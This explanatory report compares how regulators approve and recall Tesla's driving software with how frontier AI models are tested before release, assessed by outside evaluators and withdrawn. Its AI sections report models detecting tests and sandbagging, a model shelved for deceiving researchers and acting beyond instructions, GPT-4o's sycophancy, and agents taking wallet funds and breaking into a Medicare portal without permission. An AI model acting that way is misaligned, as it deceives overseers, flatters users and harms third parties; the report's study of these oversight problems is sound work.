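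NHTSA could not calculate how often cars crashed with Autopilot on. Tesla received data mostly from crashes in which an air bag or similar device had fired, and air bags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla therefore did not know about every crash, even though its cars were connected to the internet.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, tightened checks on drivers' attention, and suspended Autopilot for one week for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and 99% by the end of 2025, compared with about two-thirds in an ordinary recall.

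### Did the update fix the defect?

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with reported injuries (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The crashes were of the same three types investigators had seen before the recall: frontal collisions, skids on slippery roads, and crashes after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

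The accidental switch-offs happened when a driver nudged the steering wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but drifted out of its lane. Tesla's update added a setting that made a nudge cancel both. But owners of recalled cars had to turn the setting on in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving.

NHTSA also tested the update with the driver-facing camera covered. Its testers could find no difference in when the warnings began, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla had since adjusted the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks. It had also released updates for related problems, including skidding on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

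Twenty crashes among more than 1.8 million updated cars do not show that the remedy failed, since even a good remedy would not prevent every crash. The crash rate per mile matters more, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update so it could compare the rates. The camera test and the optional setting are better evidence of weakness because they concern the remedy itself.

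A software fix for driverless taxis has raised similar doubts. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, some of which had broken the rules for passing school buses. The car-trade publication CBT News reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing its fix.

### The crash-reporting order

Manufacturers reported more than half of the 956 crashes to NHTSA under a standing order it issued in June 2021. The order covered crashes in which a driver-assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of impact. Manufacturers had to report such a crash, normally within a day of learning about it, if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an air bag or left a car needing a tow.

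NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance if the only reason to report it is that a vehicle was towed. This saves companies paperwork, but NHTSA loses some reports of less severe crashes, which can reveal a pattern before anyone dies. The change also makes it hard to compare crash counts from before and after it.

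Crash reports can arrive months late. Tesla did not report a fatal November 2023 crash involving FSD until June 2024, and it later told NHTSA that data limitations had kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit into why Tesla had submitted many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

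The public learns less than NHTSA does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings, but the published records were redacted. A report that a system was engaged also does not prove it caused the crash. Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that federal investigators found the driver in one fatal crash had overridden FSD.

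### American investigations in 2026

NHTSA's most advanced investigation of FSD concerns poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, dust or fog impairs their view. In March 2026, after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. In the crashes it reviewed, the software gave a warning only just before impact or not at all, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

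Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and started work on an improved version of the detection software the next day. Tesla's analysis was that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it still did not know when Tesla had sent out the new version or which cars had it.

A separate investigation of 2.88 million cars, opened in October 2025, concerns allegations that FSD ran red lights and steered into oncoming lanes. NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report.

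NHTSA has also let Tesla fix software without a recall. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move their cars by remote control. The incidents had been rare and minor, and Tesla had improved the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla sent out six updates while the investigation was open. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, noted that NHTSA did not rule out a defect and could reopen the case.

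NHTSA began auditing the certification of Tesla's driverless taxi, the Cybercab, on the day the car entered commercial service. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how much Tesla's certification relied on the company deciding that some standards did not apply. In October 2026, the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis had sped in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes.

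### The European rules

Europe takes its specific rules for these systems from the United Nations. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway and the driver may look away. The system must give the driver time to take over, stop the car if the driver does not respond, and record when it was in control. The regulation first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation does not cover Autopilot or FSD, because drivers must supervise them throughout.

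UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that the driver supervises. These systems must check that the driver is paying attention, give increasingly urgent warnings, and become unavailable to drivers who repeatedly fail to respond. These are the controls that NHTSA found too weak in Autopilot. Manufacturers must also monitor how their systems perform on the road and report to the approval authority.

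UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in general and is the clearest example of process approval in vehicle law. Before approving a type of car that accepts updates, the authority must examine the manufacturer's procedures for preparing and releasing them. The manufacturer must show that it can identify the software in each car, work out which other systems an update might affect, protect the update from tampering, and tell owners what the update changes. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, during which the authority can check whether the manufacturer still follows its procedures.

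The certificate does not give the manufacturer permission to change anything it likes. For each update, it has to follow these steps:

1. It assesses whether the update could affect a system that an authority has approved, or add or enable a function that the car lacked at approval, and records its reasoning.
2. If the update does neither, as with a new music player, the company can release it without asking anyone.
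3. If the update affects the approval, the company must go to the authority first. As with any other design change, the authority decides whether the car needs an extension or a new approval.
4. If the authority grants an extension or a new approval, the manufacturer changes an identification number linked to the approved software. Inspectors can read this number to check which approval the software in a car falls under.

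The first step depends on the manufacturer's judgement, so the European system includes some self-certification. The authority can inspect the records later, but a company that wrongly decides an update is harmless can release it straight away. Learned software makes the judgement harder, because retraining it could change how a car behaves at thousands of junctions without adding a function or altering any figure in the approval file.

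### Europe's decisions on Tesla

FSD did not fit the existing European rules, so Tesla needed the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of the type-approval regulation. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says an applicant may depart from the established requirements if it can prove its technology is at least as safe. RDW, the Dutch authority, granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026.

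Tesla's application covered more than 400 requirements. Electrek (2026) reported that the application drew on 1.6 million km of driving on EU roads and over 4,500 test-track scenarios. RDW spent more than 18 months on the case and carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review the statistics. The main comparison was between test cars using FSD in Europe and recent Teslas without it.

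This is far more evidence than American law required, but it is too little to show how often the system kills people. About five people die for every billion kilometres driven on Dutch roads. At that rate, we would expect 0.009 deaths in RDW's 1.8 million km of data, so an absence of deaths would be almost no evidence of safety. The system would need about 600 million km without a death (3 ÷ 5 per billion) before we could be 95% confident that it was no worse than average. RDW therefore had to rely on less serious events and on tests of particular situations. The people driving the test cars were probably more attentive than ordinary owners, and inattentive owners were the main danger with Autopilot.

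RDW's description of the result became more cautious. In April RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it strictly monitors the driver. After questions in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW called it "at least as safe". It also reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with FSD had covered about 24 million km since approval "without any relevant incidents", though it did not say how much of that distance they drove with the system on. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually.

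Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted the Dutch approval by mid-June (Shahan, 2026, *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*). EU-wide approval requires a vote by a committee of all the member states. The road-safety group ETSC objected that this committee meets in private and might allow hands-off driving in every European city based on one country's decision. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, ETSC asked RDW whether anyone had tested the system in other member states and how RDW had established that it would be equally safe on their roads.

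Several governments had similar doubts. The version RDW approved could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut the margin to 10%, tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW had to approve the changes, and announced its approval in early November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026).

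The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting. It is due to meet again on 15 December 2026, and the draft agenda mentions a "possible vote". Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By late November, twelve countries with about 28.7% of the population had approved the system nationally (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026). Germany's transport minister supported approval in October, and France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). If Germany, France and all twelve of those countries vote yes, Tesla will have 14 countries with roughly 62% of the population and will still need at least one more. A rejection would also invalidate the national approvals.

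### Comparing the two regimes

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First public use of FSD | Late 2020 | April 2026, in the Netherlands |
| Evidence required before release | None specific to the software | Proof of equivalent safety, which RDW examined for over 18 months |
| Recorded harm | 14 deaths in frontal Autopilot crashes before the recall; one death in the FSD visibility cases and 23 injuries in the traffic-violation cases | No relevant incidents in about 24 million km, according to RDW |
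| Correction | Autopilot recall 28 months after the investigation opened | Lower speed margin about seven months after approval |

The difference in recorded harm is weak evidence about which regime is safer. The American investigations cover millions of cars over several years, while the Dutch figures cover 40,000 cars over about two months. RDW also warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. Europeans had used a more limited version of Autopilot for years under ordinary approvals, so Europe allowed some of Tesla's software on the road before it had proof.

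European drivers received FSD after more than five years of use in the United States. Tesla says it trained the system on billions of kilometres of real driving, most of which must have been outside Europe. American drivers and other road users therefore bore much of the risk of making the software good enough for RDW to approve. If every country had required approval first, Tesla would have had much less data to learn from, and regulators would have had less evidence to judge.

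RDW's examination accounted for only part of the delay. Regulation 171 came into force in September 2024, around the time RDW began its examination. For most of the preceding four years, Europe had no rule designed for such a system, and an exemption was the only route to approval. Whether the delay led to deaths depends on whether FSD prevents crashes, which is disputed. A Reuters investigation in October 2026 found the evidence weaker than Tesla claimed, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026).

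The regimes clearly affected who had to act when officials were worried. NHTSA needed more than two years and hundreds of crash files to get stricter driver monitoring in Autopilot, and then doubted that the update was adequate. European governments got stricter monitoring and a lower speed margin without proving that anyone had been hurt, because Tesla was using the exemption route and needed their votes. An ordinary approval by RDW would have been valid throughout the EU at once, with the 50% margin included.

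The American system allows faster corrections because Tesla can send out a fix without waiting for permission. But Tesla did not begin improving its visibility software until seven months after the fatal crash, when it reported the crash to NHTSA. The delay came from recognising the problem and deciding to act, and a connected fleet did not remove it.

Outsiders have trouble checking the evidence in both Europe and the United States. Tesla asked for its European safety file to remain sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026), and RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can release. Independent researchers therefore cannot repeat RDW's comparison of cars with and without FSD. In the United States, redactions in crash reports make it hard for them to establish what the software did before a crash.

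## What can tests before release establish about a frontier AI model?

RDW had only 1.8 million km of driving data for judging Tesla's software, but it knew what the software was for. A frontier model has thousands of possible uses, and testers need to know both whether it can do something harmful and whether it would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates these questions because proof that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. A model that can write working malware may refuse every request for it, while a less capable one may delete files without being asked.

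Tests before release leave uncertainty about a model for four main reasons. Testers may not draw out everything the model can do. The model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Tools and further training can add abilities after release. The public also uses a model in far more ways than any set of tests covers.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a model that scores low on a virology test may lack the knowledge or may only have declined to answer. To tell these apart, OpenAI gives some testers "helpful-only" versions that answer any request, however harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how experts tried their own biological scenarios on such a version and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

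Open-weight models need a harsher test, because anyone can train them further on dangerous material. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it further in areas such as biology and hacking to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outside assessors to review the method rather than repeat the work, because few organisations other than the large AI companies have the necessary computers and expertise. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments. An approval authority without similar resources would have to rely on the developer's experiments, much as Japan's authorities relied on data from carmakers.

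The form of a question affects the score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the models scored 9.2 percentage points higher with the list. The higher score is not necessarily more accurate, because a model can guess from a list and Gringras had to grade the two formats differently.

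*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, describes how this uncertainty has already affected releases. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had not shown that the models could do this.

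### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than in use, as a car with a defeat device does. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, but a model can acquire the same tendency in training without anyone intending it, which leaves investigators with no suspicious code to find and nobody to question.

Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They conclude that testing models reliably before release has become harder and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A model may also perform below its real ability when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

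METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, raised the problem of test awareness when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report assessed the risk that the model would sabotage work or act against Anthropic's intentions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such actions was "very low but not negligible". But it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested to METR that there might be more. It recommended investigating test awareness more deeply. The review is evidence that the problem is serious enough to lower confidence in a real assessment, but it does not measure the size of the effect.

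One defence is to read the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI gave several outside groups direct access to this reasoning in GPT-5, which helped them identify sandbagging and scheming that the answers alone might not have revealed. But this check fails if the reasoning hides the model's aims, and METR recommended investigating that possibility more deeply.

### Abilities that arrive after release

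According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. Some improvements don't change the model's weights. For example, a customer can use software known as a scaffold to connect the model to a web browser, a company's files or other models. An authority could therefore approve a model in March and face a more capable product with the same weights in September.

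Gringras measured how scaffolds affect safety scores in 60,112 graded runs of six leading models. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. On average, two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points.

The third scaffold, which splits a task into parts, sends them to separate workers running the same model, and combines their answers, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The main cause was that the scaffold usually dropped the list of possible answers when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the workers received a different kind of question. Tests of the bare model alone would not have revealed this.

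The effect also differed widely between models, which the average did not show. On the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. So a regulator could not test a scaffold with one model and assume the same result for another. Gringras argues that testers must examine each configuration separately, and that a model's release should not depend on a single overall safety score.

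These tests cover everyday faults, so they do not show whether an ability to plan a cyberattack varies as much. Gringras also built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks an independent team to repeat the work. Whatever the exact numbers, an approval authority has the practical difficulty that an outside company may change an AI model without the developer knowing. Under the UN rules for car software, by contrast, the manufacturer decides whether an update affects the approval.

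### More uses than any test can cover

By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. These users include some with no training in the subject they ask about and some who want to cause harm. In 2025 the technology news site VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that designing test scenarios involves more choices than any single research team can explore.

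A model's answer can depend on who asks. Gringras cites a medical benchmark, IatroBench, that presented the same clinical case as a question from a patient and as a consultation from a doctor. All five models it could test gave the patient less information than the doctor. If doctors had written every question in their professional style, the test would have overstated what patients could learn from the models.

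### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even if testers could imitate real use perfectly, they would still miss rare failures. Suppose that a model fails on a proportion *p* of tasks. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this probability at 5%:

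(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The same limit applied to the Dutch driving data.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures in 100 million comparable uses |
|---|---|---|
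| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate may be zero, but the trials cannot rule out a rate of 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. A company could tolerate 30,000 bad recipes, but not 30,000 sets of usable instructions for making a pathogen. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval works partly because harmful side effects are likely to appear often enough in trials for statistical analysis.

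The formula also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and AI tests often meet neither condition. If testers generate 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 scenarios, they may learn little more than they would from 100 trials, which are consistent with a failure rate of 3% even if none of them fails.

Grading errors also weaken the result. An automated grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound to 6/*n*. Such errors are a realistic worry, since Gringras found that replacing an AI judge with a simple search for refusal words would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

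Hostile users depart furthest from the assumption, because they look for failures and try again when they don't find one. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.03% chance of success, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer may notice and block such a person if it hosts the model, but it would not see the attempts if the person were running an open-weight model.

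Tests can also overestimate the risk. Testers often choose harder situations than ordinary users create, so if a model passes every test, failures in everyday use may be much rarer than 3/*n*. But testers need data from real use to calculate how much rarer.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Common failures are much easier to find than rare ones. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 300 trials. Tests before release are therefore well suited to catching frequent misbehavior. In September 2026, such tests led OpenAI to cancel a launch.

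On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, launched only weeks earlier, especially in doing tasks without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model had also gone beyond what users asked without checking back for further directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers.

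These faults are especially serious in a model meant to work unsupervised. OpenAI's decision not to release the model is good evidence that tests can find dangerous behaviour, because the company had a commercial reason to ignore the results. It is also an example of self-certification working as its supporters hope, in that the maker tested its own product, found faults and kept it off the market.

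But one success does not show how often such tests miss something. To estimate that, we would need to know how many of the models that passed went on to misbehave in similar ways. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the results itself. Another company, or OpenAI under greater commercial pressure, might have released a model with the same results.

Cancelling the release did not remove every risk. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe when used inside the company as well as by customers. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions can damage the developer's own systems long before the developer applies to sell it, so a test just before release comes too late to prevent some harms.

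### What outside assessors may see and publish

Outside assessors can check a developer's judgement, but the developer usually controls what they see and what they can publish. OpenAI's 2025 account of its testing programme quotes contracts that required testers to get its written approval before publishing. In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors work inside their companies, with more freedom to publish.

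Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information was commercially sensitive or might help malicious users. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

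METR's first weeks at Anthropic show how much evidence redaction can still remove from a public report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

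On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of the other two agreements in more detail.

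| Assessor | Time and access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks for its November assessment; access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it |
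| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, with their raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). All three assessors in the table may tell the public when restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, but the staff it sends need OpenAI's approval.

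Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise but welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily.

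The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most important limit for anyone who wants a check before release. If Transluce found a serious fault in an unreleased model, it could not warn the public. It would send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company, but outsiders would depend on them to act. A government authority with the power to refuse approval could keep the evidence confidential and still stop the release.

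### Proving presence and absence

Tests can give strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model repeatedly breaks into a well-defended test network, it has that ability, at least with the tools the testers gave it. Some positive results are misleading, such as when the model saw the answers during training or the test network is easier to attack than a real one, but testers can check for these problems by writing new tasks and making the network more realistic. Tests can also give strong evidence of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI could establish that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people by observing it do so, without predicting every situation in which it would.

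Tests give much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A failed attempt shows only that these testers did not succeed with these methods. Testers can make the result more convincing by removing the model's refusals, training it on the dangerous task, and testing it with the tools that users are likely to add. If the model still fails at the easy steps, it probably cannot complete the whole task. That argument worked better for older models, and by 2025 several companies could no longer make it about biological weapons.

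Claims that a model will behave well are even harder to support, because extra training cannot settle them in the same way and the model may detect that it is being tested. An authority could reasonably refuse approval if tests clearly found a problem, but its approval of a model with clean results would mean much less than a crash-test certificate.

In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. An authority deciding whether to approve the model before release would not have had that evidence.

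## Can a frontier AI model be recalled?

To recall an AI model, somebody has to notice the harm, attribute it to the model, withdraw or repair the model, and undo the damage. How much of this is possible depends mainly on who holds the model's weights.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Developer can search its records; users and victims can complain | Users and victims can complain | Victims may notice; the developer may not even know of the theft |
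| Attribute it to the model | Developer can match its records to an incident | Difficult, because any records belong to whoever ran the model | More difficult still, because the thief hides the model's use |
| Withdraw or repair the model | Possible for every user within hours or days | Developer can stop distributing it and offer a new version, but old copies remain | Possible only by finding and seizing every copy |
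| Undo the damage | Sometimes possible, if records show what the model did | Harder without records | Harder without records |

Hosted models are far easier to recall than cars. A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every user at once, whereas about a third of recalled cars are still unrepaired 15 months after a remedy becomes available. Two examples are a withdrawal that the developer chose to make and one that a government ordered.

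### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's standard behaviour tests of the update looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the trial and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

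OpenAI had started to reward the model in training partly for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and it judged trials partly by the same ratings. People often approve of answers that flatter them, so the trial was probably poorly suited to catching a fault that this reward had helped to create.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and VentureBeat reported that it had even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy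 in GPT‑4o*. The company released and withdrew the faulty update in about five days, whereas the Takata recall was still incomplete after more than a decade.

This was an unusually easy recall. Users could see the fault and knew which product had it, and OpenAI had a replacement ready. But the company's account describes no attempt to find people who had acted on the model's bad advice. The opinion post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that even after the rollback, GPT-4o was a major cause of delusions and suicides among users. Such harm is much harder to attribute to a model than flattery is, because it can develop over months and people already in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

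### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a more limited version of Mythos). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier.

The department used export controls, which usually restrict sensitive goods and technology going abroad. Anthropic needed a licence to export the models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order did not forbid Americans from using the models. But Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

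The government cited national security but did not publish the order. Anthropic said officials were concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department acted after another company claimed to have found such a method, Arab News reported. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, already known and present in other public models. It disagreed that they justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, according to The Standing (2026). That website tracks federal action against the government's critics and classes the order as retaliation against Anthropic.

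In late June the government let Anthropic provide the models to selected partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. But it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

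The public therefore could not tell how serious the flaw had been or whether Anthropic had fixed it. By contrast, when Tesla recalled Autopilot, NHTSA published the alleged defect and the remedy, and later its doubts about whether the remedy worked. The Commerce Department acted without consulting other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the law did not require an interagency review. Acting alone may have saved time, but it gave other agencies no chance to catch a mistake. The episode showed that a government can get a hosted frontier model switched off within a day, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can tell which models they should switch off.

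### The cost of switching a model off

Withdrawing a model can disrupt its users more than a car recall disrupts drivers. Most recalled cars remain drivable until a dealer repairs them, but a withdrawn model stops working for everyone at once. A company that has built software around the model must switch to another and retest the software, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. If a hospital or an electricity company relies on the model, a sudden withdrawal could itself put people in danger.

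Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. The same order a year later would probably have done far more damage. As customers come to depend on a model, officials have more reason to wait for stronger evidence before withdrawing it, and the developer has a stronger argument for delay. A mistaken withdrawal is a false rejection too, and it also disrupts the work people have already organised around the product.

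Narrower restrictions would cause less disruption. A developer can block one kind of request, disconnect a tool or suspend a group of users if it has prepared the controls in advance. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, its American customers could have kept access to both models.

### How long it takes to notice

Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery within days because they were reading its answers. They are less likely to notice the actions of an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps.

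By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, on 26 June, a model took money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission and used it to complete a test. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because it had found the wallet's details in public. OpenAI discovered the incident in September.

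Another case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

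| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
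| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review of billions of test and training runs, and another 29 days to report it. It sent the report to an address meant for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the breach might have affected three other government systems and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

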